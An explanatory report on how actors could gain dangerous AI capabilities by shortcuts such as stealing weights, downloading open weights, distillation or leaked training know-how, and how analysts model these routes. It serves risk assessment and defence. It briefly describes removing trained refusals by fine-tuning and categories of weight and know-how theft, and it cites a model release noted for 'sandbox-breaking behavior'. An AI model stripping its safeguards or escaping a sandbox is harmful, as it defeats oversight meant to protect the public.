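# Where AI development offers shortcuts to dangerous capabilities, and how they are assessed

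## How a frontier model is built, and what counts as a shortcut

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them, because developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Some of the abilities that make these models useful to a biologist or a security engineer could also help someone make a biological weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Instead of building a model from scratch, a person who wants that help could learn the methods, steal a finished model, download one that a developer has published, train a cheap model on an expensive model's answers, or open an account to use one. How much each route saves depends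 on how developers make a model and when they add protections.

### The life of a model

Engineers usually divide the development of a frontier model into stages by workflow. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides it by exposure instead. A new stage begins wherever there is a material change in who has access, what exists to attack or take, or how people reach it. The scheme has 32 stages, but a much coarser division is enough to follow one model from idea to product.

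Before any training starts, the company has know-how, including algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design choices that improve AI systems or make them cheaper to train. This knowledge is in code, internal documents and the heads of the staff, who publish some of it and take some of it to their next employer. The company also needs data. Developers and data workers collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates, filter out some harmful content and label examples by hand. Some of these workers may be outside contractors, so people who are not employees can have access even at this stage.

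Pretraining, the long and expensive stage, comes next. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, a file of weights that encodes broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers save copies during the run, so unfinished weight files exist well before it ends. Normally only the project's engineers can access these files, and possibly some data centre staff if the company rents its chips.

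A model's weights are worth protecting even before the model is finished. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that pretrained models have broad capabilities and no built-in safety protocols. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the pretraining of its next model to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights before the run began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

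Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others, using either human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Post-training adds skill, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. It also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Someone who took the base model would therefore get a model without trained refusals, but it would also lack some of the finished product's skill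 unless they did that training themselves.

The finished weights are then kept in storage and on the servers that run them. Employees usually use the model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, where the company trains and tests models in isolated environments, from internal deployment, where staff use them for practical work, and from external deployment to outside people and organisations. Staff may face fewer restrictions than the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, recommends that developers of highly capable systems plan for malicious insiders and take account of internal tools that are less restricted than their products.

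Most customers use a frontier model as a hosted model, which they can reach only through a provider's servers. They send requests through an account and can save the answers, but they never hold the weights. Hosting lets the provider add software that helps the model plan and use tools. It also lets the provider block harmful requests or answers with filters, check who customers are, and monitor what they do. These protective measures, together with the refusals trained into the model, are the model's safeguards. A provider can also reserve its most capable version for approved customers, so an account doesn't always give access to everything.

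The company may instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own or rented chips, and alter it. These alterations are the last stage of the imagined model's life. A hospital might fine-tune it on radiology images, and a hobbyist might remove its refusals. Even when the weights stay private, another developer can collect the hosted model's outputs and train a different model on them. This is called distillation, and it is adversarial when the provider has not authorised it.

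### Which capabilities count as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could materially help someone cause severe harm. In practice, developers define these capabilities in their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies. METR found that help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks were among the most common threats covered, and many of the policies treat chemical weapons alongside biological ones. A third common concern, the automation of AI research, has less to do with deliberate misuse.

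For biology and chemistry, the definitions depend on who receives the help and how new the weapon is. Anthropic sets its lower threshold at systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to design and deploy a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

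OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Under its policy, as METR quotes it, a model is "High" in this category if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. Microsoft also uses a lower grade, "Medium", for a model that gives an expert some help with a known threat.

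The definitions differ more than they appear to, because they compare a model's help with different baselines. OpenAI measures its High level against the tools available in 2021. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both are measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful or equivalent task with the model than without it. The result can depend on the choice of baseline and on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do.

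OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber danger as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, either by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by increasing the damage an operation can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the company's Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

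A current example is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and rated Critical, above the High rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those were previously unknown. Most of these figures are OpenAI's own. The category is awkward because the same ability that could help attackers also let Mozilla begin issuing fixes.

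### What makes a route a shortcut

A shortcut lets an actor gain a capability with a small fraction of the time, money or skill needed to build it independently. Building independently means doing the research, gathering the data, paying for the training run and carrying out the post-training. If reaching a given level of capability independently would cost B, and reaching it by another route costs R, a smaller R/B means a bigger shortcut. The ratio can also compare months of delay or the number of skilled people required.

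The two costs, B and R, have to refer to the same capability. A cheap copy that matches the original at writing emails but not at finding security flaws is a shortcut only to writing emails. R should also include the cost of everything the actor still has to provide, such as chips to run a model or specialists to adapt it. B tends to fall over time, because better methods make a model of any fixed ability cheaper to build.

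Shortcuts exist partly because a developer pays for training once, while copying or using the result costs far less. For example, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, which covers chips, data centres and power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that $2.38 billion of this went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Nearly 12,000 organisations each pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, less than a fifty-thousandth of that $5.93 billion. The comparison is loose, because the research total covers several models and many experiments, and customers rent the ability under Anthropic's supervision and do not own it.

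Copying the weights is cheaper still, relative to what the file cost to make. If the imagined model had a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the file would be one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model would take a set of specialised chips, but nobody would have to repeat the training. But how hard it is to steal a private file depends on how well the company guards it and on whether the attacker is an amateur or a state.

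The other reason is that developers add most safeguards late. They train refusals in post-training, and add filters, account checks and monitoring only when they put the model on a server. They can also filter dangerous material out of the data before pretraining, which keeps what the model never learned out of every copy. But the Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that developers relied more heavily on measures applied after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably. Batzolis and colleagues mapped two widely used standards and the EU's AI Act onto their stages, and found that the required documentation and logging also cluster around deployment, whereas the choices that set a model's capabilities come earlier, when regulators see least. They based the mapping on a reading of the texts, not on measurement, but the pattern fits what developers describe.

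A shortcut that departs from the usual development process before a safeguard is added bypasses that safeguard. Someone who takes the model's weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that operate on the server.

| Route | What the actor gets | What the actor must still supply | What happens to the developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the methods | Know-how | Data, computing power and a full training run | None carry over |
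| Taking private weights | A finished or unfinished file | Chips to run it | Refusals come with a finished file; filters, account checks and monitoring stay behind |
| Downloading open weights | A finished file | Chips to run it | Refusals come with the file, but the actor can try to train them away |
| Training on outputs | A collection of answers | A second model and the means to train it | They can limit the collecting, but have no hold on the second model |
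| Using the hosted model | Answers, one request at a time | An account and the fee | All of them apply |

Refusals are hard to classify in the table because they are part of the weights, and so are copied with the file, but are easy to remove. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo it.

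The same model can be released with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, share one underlying model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Fable is broadly available, and its filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks. Anthropic answers blocked requests with a different model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply for access through verification programmes. A thief who copied the shared weights would get the model behind both products without Anthropic's filters.

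### Having a capability and causing harm

Someone who gets a capable model by any of these routes still has to want to do harm, choose a workable plan, get the materials or access, carry out the practical steps and avoid being stopped. In biology the practical steps include laboratory work, so one of Meta's threat scenarios, as quoted by METR, concerns whether small groups with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. In cyberattacks more of the work happens on a computer, so a model can do more of it. But an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed works only against those who have not installed the fix.

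Developers use a threat model to describe the specific way a capability could lead to harm. Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. Anthropic judges overall risk by considering capabilities, threat models and current safeguards together. A shortcut increases the number of people who have a capability. The harm that follows depends on the other steps from capability to harm, and on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what those people could already do without it.

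## How analysts map the routes and find the shortest

To judge how soon someone could gain a dangerous capability, an analyst has to compare several routes to it, each with its own steps. Researchers have no agreed method of doing this for AI, but they have worked out parts of one. RAND, an American research organisation, has graded attackers by their resources. A US government institute has issued guidance on tracing misuse from the actor to the harm, and other researchers have mapped the events between a capable model and a disaster.

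An analyst can combine these by choosing a harm and an actor, then listing what the actor already has, the routes to whatever is missing, and the steps in each route. The analyst then estimates how hard each step is, finds the one that limits the actor, and works out which route the actor would finish first.

### Choosing a harm and an actor

The main official guidance in the United States is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, which of those tasks a model could help with, and the harm that would follow. The guidance is voluntary and still a draft. NIST released this second version after more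 than 70 experts commented on the first, from July 2024. The second consultation closed on 15 March 2025, the latest event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, and no final version appears to have followed.

For biology, the institute's example scenarios include releasing a known germ that could start an epidemic, releasing a non-transmissible agent in a crowded place, and designing a new or enhanced agent. The institute separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with doctoral-level training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

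*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five operational capacities, which are classes describing how much an attacker can put into a single operation against an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions to study the theft of know-how.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
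| OC1, amateur | One, with limited security experience | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, opportunistic professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure or, for the insider, access to the organisation |
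| OC4, leading cyber institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top priority of a top state | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several of them. A capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-priority attack. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations worldwide get OC5 resources. RAND put insiders and outside criminals together in OC3, the most mixed class, because a company needs a similar level of investment to defend against either.

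These classes are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a model afterwards. A microbiologist who needs no help in the laboratory might be an OC1 hacker, and a crime syndicate could reach OC3 without anyone who has ever grown a virus. An analyst studying biological misuse therefore needs a profile of the attacker's scientific skill as well as RAND's class.

### What the actor already has

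In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS intern Carter Musheno describes this stage using a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate, including money, expertise, materials, equipment and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, AI can add others, and the analyst has to ask which are still missing.

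Musheno gives a harmless example from biology. In 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The models supplied designs the team could not easily have produced otherwise, but the team also needed its own experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. Someone without these would gain much less from the models.

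Musheno wants evaluators to report which bottleneck a model removes for a named actor, how much speed, scale, reliability or concealment the actor gains, and which physical constraints remain. He also wants them to consider whether the same ability helps defenders. This approach organises the questions, but he proposes no scale for measuring the ladder's rungs. The ladder can also make resources look interchangeable. For example, a group with plenty of money but no virologist may be further from making a pathogen than one would expect from its budget.

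The actor's starting point also affects which routes are worth taking. A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without the means to train a model, but as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, the thief could sell it to someone better equipped. An analyst who studies each actor separately may therefore miss a route that involves two of them.

### Breaking the routes into steps

The analyst next lists the ways the actor could get what they lack, from learning the methods to using a hosted model. Some of these may be unnecessary for the chosen harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that red teams, testers who act as attackers, consider every level of access from a limited online service to the model's weights, and find the lowest level at which they can reach their goal. An actor who can cause the harm with an ordinary account has no reason to steal the weights.

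A complete map then continues from the capability to the harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models this part for six kinds of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Each model links a hazard to an event and a consequence. In the biological case, a developer releases an AI tool for biological design, a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent, and people fall ill. In the cyber case, the harm depends on the target. AI agents could in theory carry out the whole attack without human involvement.

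These diagrams show where a barrier could go, either early, to limit what the model can do, or late, to limit the damage. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers only one scenario and assigns no probabilities. The diagrams also begin with an already deployed model, so the analyst has to add the steps the actor takes to obtain it.

For each step, the analyst estimates the time and money it takes, the skill it demands, the chance that someone notices, and whether anyone could undo it. Cost is easy to get wrong because it varies by actor. A tool for breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that a state that already maintains such tools pays far less to reuse one. Detection matters only if it comes while someone can still stop the actor, and RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Two equally fast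 routes can differ in how easily someone could reverse them. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, but has very few options once the model's weights are widely available.

RAND's 2024 study is the most detailed attempt to estimate such steps for AI. The team listed 38 attack methods that could contribute to the theft of weights, and gave each a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for every class of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation using that method is to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary security. It accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, which suggests that some defences are worth building only against the strongest attackers. The scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying them would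 not give the chance of a successful theft.

### Finding the step that limits the actor

With real probabilities, the calculation is simple. Let p₁ be the chance that the actor completes the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second given that the first succeeded, and so on. The chance of completing the whole route is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a hypothetical route has five steps, four with a 0.8 chance of success and one with a 0.1 chance. The chance of completing the route is 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.04. If a model raises the weak step to 0.8, the chance becomes about 0.33, eight times as high. Making one of the easier steps certain would raise it only to about 0.05, because the weak step would still limit the actor, so help with that step is worth far more than help elsewhere.

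A route is never more likely to succeed than its least likely step. This also helps in testing models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that weak performance on one part of a complex task can be a strong sign that the model will do badly at the whole task, and that the part is often cheaper and safer to test.

For a defender, halving the chance that an attacker completes any one step halves the chance that the attacker completes the route. The best place for a barrier is therefore the step where it reduces that chance most for the money and effort it takes, which may be a step that the attacker finds easy. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders without knowing which model a customer has used or how the customer got it.

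All of this assumes one attempt at each step. Someone who can make ten independent attempts at the 0.1 step has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, of succeeding at least once. Trying again often takes little time or money on a computer but can take weeks and more materials in a laboratory. A low success rate per attempt is therefore a weaker barrier to a cyberattack than to making a pathogen.

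### Finding the route that finishes first

An actor with several routes needs only one of them to work. If the routes would take T₁, T₂ and so on, the waiting time is

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ)

Suppose a well-funded group wants a capability that only one hosted model has, and the provider's safeguards block the group from using it. The group could wait 6 months for another developer to publish an equally capable open-weight model. It could also distil the hosted model in 8 months, steal its weights in 14, or train its own model independently in 30. These figures are invented.

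| Routes closed | Fastest route left | Wait in months | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open release | 6 | 0 |
| Open release | Distillation | 8 | 2 |
| Distillation | Open release | 6 | 0 |
| Open release and distillation | Theft | 14 | 8 |
| Open release, distillation and theft | Independent training | 30 | 24 |

Closing the open-release route delays the group by 2 months. The delay would be 24 months only if independent training were its only alternative. Blocking distillation causes no delay while the group can wait for the open release, but adds another 6 months once that route is closed. The delay from each barrier depends on which others are already in place, so it makes little sense to add up the delays each would cause alone.

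The answer also depends on the actor. An amateur might have no realistic chance of stealing the weights or paying for a training run, and closing the first two routes would then stop the amateur altogether. The same measures would only delay the well-funded group until month 14. Stolen know-how might cut independent training from 30 months to 20, but that wouldn't shorten the group's wait while any faster route stayed open.

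The minimum assumes that the group can pursue all the routes at once or knows from the start which will be fastest. A group that spent 14 months on a failed theft and then started training a model would need 44 months. Uncertainty about how long each route takes can shorten the expected wait. If two independent routes are each equally likely to take 4 months or 12, each takes 8 on average, but the faster of the two takes only 6 on average. An analyst who compares the routes' average times would therefore overestimate the wait.

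### Marginal risk and its baseline

The U.S. AI Safety Institute applies its guidance to marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk without it. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its size, so it depends on how many people might try as well as each person's chance of success. If a model raises the chance of success per attempt by one percentage point, it adds one expected success for every hundred attempts.

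Analysts measure marginal risk against a baseline, the world without the model, which they need to state. The institute recommends that the baseline include the tools malicious actors can already use, including existing AI models. Suppose that a new model raises the chance of success at the weak step of the five-step route from 0.1 to 0.8. Against a baseline with no AI help, the model adds about 0.29 to the chance of completing the whole route. But if an older open-weight model had already raised the weak step to 0.7, the new one adds only about 0.04. Both figures are correct, so a developer could choose the baseline that suits its case.

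Comparing a model with what is already available shows whether withholding it would make a difference, which someone deciding on a release needs to know. But this comparison can miss how small increases accumulate. If seven releases each raised the weak step by 0.1, each would add about 0.04 to the overall chance, and each developer could fairly call its contribution minor, but together they would raise the chance from 0.04 to 0.33. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology, shows the accumulated change but not how much of it any one developer could still prevent, so an assessment needs both comparisons.

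### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, already uses a formal version of route mapping called acquisition path analysis. The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes it as a structured way to analyse the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material suitable for a weapon. The agency then sets technical objectives for the steps on those paths and chooses inspection measures to meet them. By the end of 2022, it had developed safeguards approaches of this kind for 133 states.

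*Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (2019) describes one version of the method, in which analysts represent a state's facilities and the flows of material within and between them as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows. A path through the graph may involve diverting declared material, misusing a declared facility, producing material in a secret facility or importing it secretly. Analysts assess how long each path would take, how much material it could yield and whether the state has the technical capacity to complete it. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, an IAEA software tool that helps analysts do this consistently and set targets for detecting individual steps.

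Nobody appears to have published an acquisition path analysis of AI capabilities. RAND's lists of attack methods are similar, but they cover only how attackers steal weights or know-how, and do not compare theft with waiting for an open release. The nuclear method would partly transfer to AI, because a secret training run, like a secret enrichment plant, needs large amounts of specialised equipment that someone has to buy, house and power.

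The comparison with nuclear material fails once a model exists. When someone diverts a kilogram of plutonium, the stock shrinks, so inspectors can look for a gap between it and the records. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so a count of the stock would not reveal the theft, and the copy can be copied again any number of times at almost no cost. The amount a route can yield per year matters for bomb material but hardly matters for weights, because one complete copy is enough. If one actor publishes a stolen model, everyone else can download it, so analysts of AI routes have to recalculate every actor's waiting time after a single leak.

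### Where the calculations go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of a route's steps gives the exact chance of completing it only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. People often estimate steps separately, although the same skills or equipment may decide several of them. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of completing each step, and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying five of these averages, as if the steps were unrelated, gives about 0.03. The correct probability is about 0.30, about ten times higher, because almost all the successes come from the skilled half.

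Looking for a single limiting step can also miss help that a general-purpose model spreads across a whole task. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the route about two and a half times as likely to succeed, without removing any obvious bottleneck. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that many tasks cannot be cleanly divided between the person and the model, and considers testing the two together the only way to measure performance on those tasks in a directly meaningful way. CSIS cites human trials in which models helped people write laboratory protocols but did not significantly help them complete the laboratory work, a difference that a test of written answers would not have shown.

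The estimated chance of completing a route also depends on how many steps the analyst divides it into. Ten steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success, give an overall chance of about 0.35, and twenty give about 0.12. Splitting every step in two without raising the estimates therefore makes the same route look much harder. Developing a weapon or breaking into a company has no natural number of steps, so two careful analysts could disagree for this reason alone.

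Many of the estimates come from a small number of experts. RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study, most of whom commented on only a minority of the attack methods. The scores are rough summaries of their opinions, not averages. The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, where a mistake could do the most harm. Public evidence can't settle these disagreements, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts for their study of know-how. These groups are large enough to rank threats roughly, but too small to support probabilities as precise as those in the examples here.

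Omissions are harder to correct. Leaving out a necessary step makes a route look easier than it is, and leaving out a route makes the actor look slower, because the calculation gives that route no chance of success. RAND assumes that attackers have methods unknown to security experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise present their 44 methods, six of them new since the 2024 study, as a starting point rather than a complete list. An analyst can at least add a line for unknown routes with a guessed time. If the well-funded group in the invented example had an unlisted route that took 10 months, closing the open-release, distillation and theft routes would delay it by 4 months instead of 24.

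## Training know-how and the falling cost of building a model

In the invented example, training a model independently was the slowest route, at 30 months, and stolen know-how cut that to 20. A leak saves time because someone else has already done the research. The cost of building a model also falls without any leak, and analysts disagree widely about how fast.

### What a leaked method saves

Some algorithmic insights concern pretraining, such as how to design the network or the best way to clean data. Others improve post-training or make a finished model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not count weights, raw data or anything already public as algorithmic insights.

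The final training run is only part of the cost of building a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final run of its V3 model used $5.6 million of computing, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, about ninety times as much. The comparison is loose because that hardware serves many projects, but it suggests that a leak saves money on the work before the final run. A rival with the recipe still pays for that run but can skip many of the earlier experiments, including the ones that failed.

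A stolen training method can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Stolen weights give the thief one model's capabilities at once, whereas a better training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who had obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made every language model they later trained more useful. The advantage lasts until others find the same method or a better one, which can take from weeks to years.

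### Why know-how is hard to guard

A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers and ban copies on laptops, but it can't confine know-how this way, because know-how is also in messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has to apply it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Participants in RAND's study thought that an idea like the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

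Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the study on 20 July 2026. Ten experts attended their two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed separately. Participants judged whether each class of attacker could carry out each attack, and whether particular defences would work. The researchers converted the pooled yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale, then compared attackers with defences to find protections that were too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Most participants were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The study is therefore better evidence of the ways know-how leaks than of how much a leak would help a rival, which RAND did not try to estimate.

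The 44 attack methods fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, which means getting information through people
- gaining access to data or networks
- gaining physical access to equipment
- attacks through suppliers

The experts judged several kinds of attack highly feasible for every class of attacker, including an amateur with $1,000. These attacks rely on exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceived employees, former staff or compromised outside software. They require little technical skill and succeed mainly because people and organisations make mistakes. Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, as the greatest concern. An employee can unintentionally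 give away a method in a conference talk, and security software would not stop it.

RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the secret knowledge their work requires. If everyone who knows a method has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87% when 200 people know it (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and about 18% when 20 do. The 1% is invented, but if enough people share a secret, at least one will probably leak it, even if they are all very careful.

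### What stronger protection would cost

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each designed to defend against the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. These levels supplement RAND's separate levels for protecting weights.

| Level | Attackers | Main additions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Basic device protection and intrusion monitoring | Minimal |
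| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Informal need-to-know sharing, staff training, exit procedures | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, document labels, staff screening, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| ISL4 | Leading cyber institutions | Isolated networks, cryptographic separation of compartments, access only in pairs or teams | Restrictions on travel, publishing and remote work |
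| ISL5 | Top priorities of top states | Isolated and shielded facilities, security-cleared staff, separate suppliers for different compartments | No remote work on protected insights, possible housing on site |

The first two levels resemble good practice at any technology company, and security-conscious firms in defence and other regulated industries already work in ways similar to ISL3. At ISL4, researchers could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. They would have to report relationships, submit publications for review and take compulsory holidays, which can expose hidden irregularities. They could also no longer use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

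Under ISL5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would make it harder for researchers to combine ideas from several areas, as they often do. The company would have to put security ahead of keeping its systems running, even during an outage. The buildings and staff clearances could take years to arrange and might require government help, so a company that waits until it has a secret worth this much protection will probably be too late. RAND says only that ISL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

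Most of the experts with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential for defending against states, while some conventional cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the cost. RAND leaves the choice of security level to each company. It also takes no position on which insights should stay secret, since publishing them can advance useful research.

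### How fast the cost falls without a leak

Even if every company kept its secrets, outsiders would still find better methods or read about them in published research. Analysts measure the effect of better methods as algorithmic efficiency, the fall in the compute (the total number of calculations in a training run) needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early estimate from OpenAI, found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, with efficiency doubling about every 16 months.

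Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the figure RAND cites for 2012 to 2023, estimates that the compute needed in pretraining halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Two analyses from December 2025 give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google DeepMind and the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates a sixfold yearly gain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it at 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how the results are averaged. Scher's overall estimate, which takes other research into account, is 20-fold. Anson Ho, who led the sixfold study, gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training, in Epoch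 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

If a training run costs C₀ today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an equally capable model will cost this much after t years:

C = C₀ / gᵗ

For a $100 million run, with hardware prices held fixed, the estimates give these results:

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
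| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | $5 million | $250,000 | 1.5 |

Cheaper hardware would reduce these costs further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as it did the year before. At that rate, the two-year cost would fall to about $6.6 million with threefold gains and $1.6 million with sixfold gains.

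A leak gives someone part of this saving early. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, someone who got all of a developer's know-how a year before it became available to others would immediately cut their training bill to a third. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, getting the know-how just six months early would cut the bill by more than half. Most leaks would reveal much less than everything a developer knows.

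The decline also weakens any barrier that depends on the size of a training run. If a government monitors only runs above a fixed amount of compute, developers will eventually be able to train equally capable models below that limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring has to start with a wide margin or expand over time.

### Why the estimates differ so much

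Ho and colleagues first combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The average value of k was 0.168, so the yearly gain was exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

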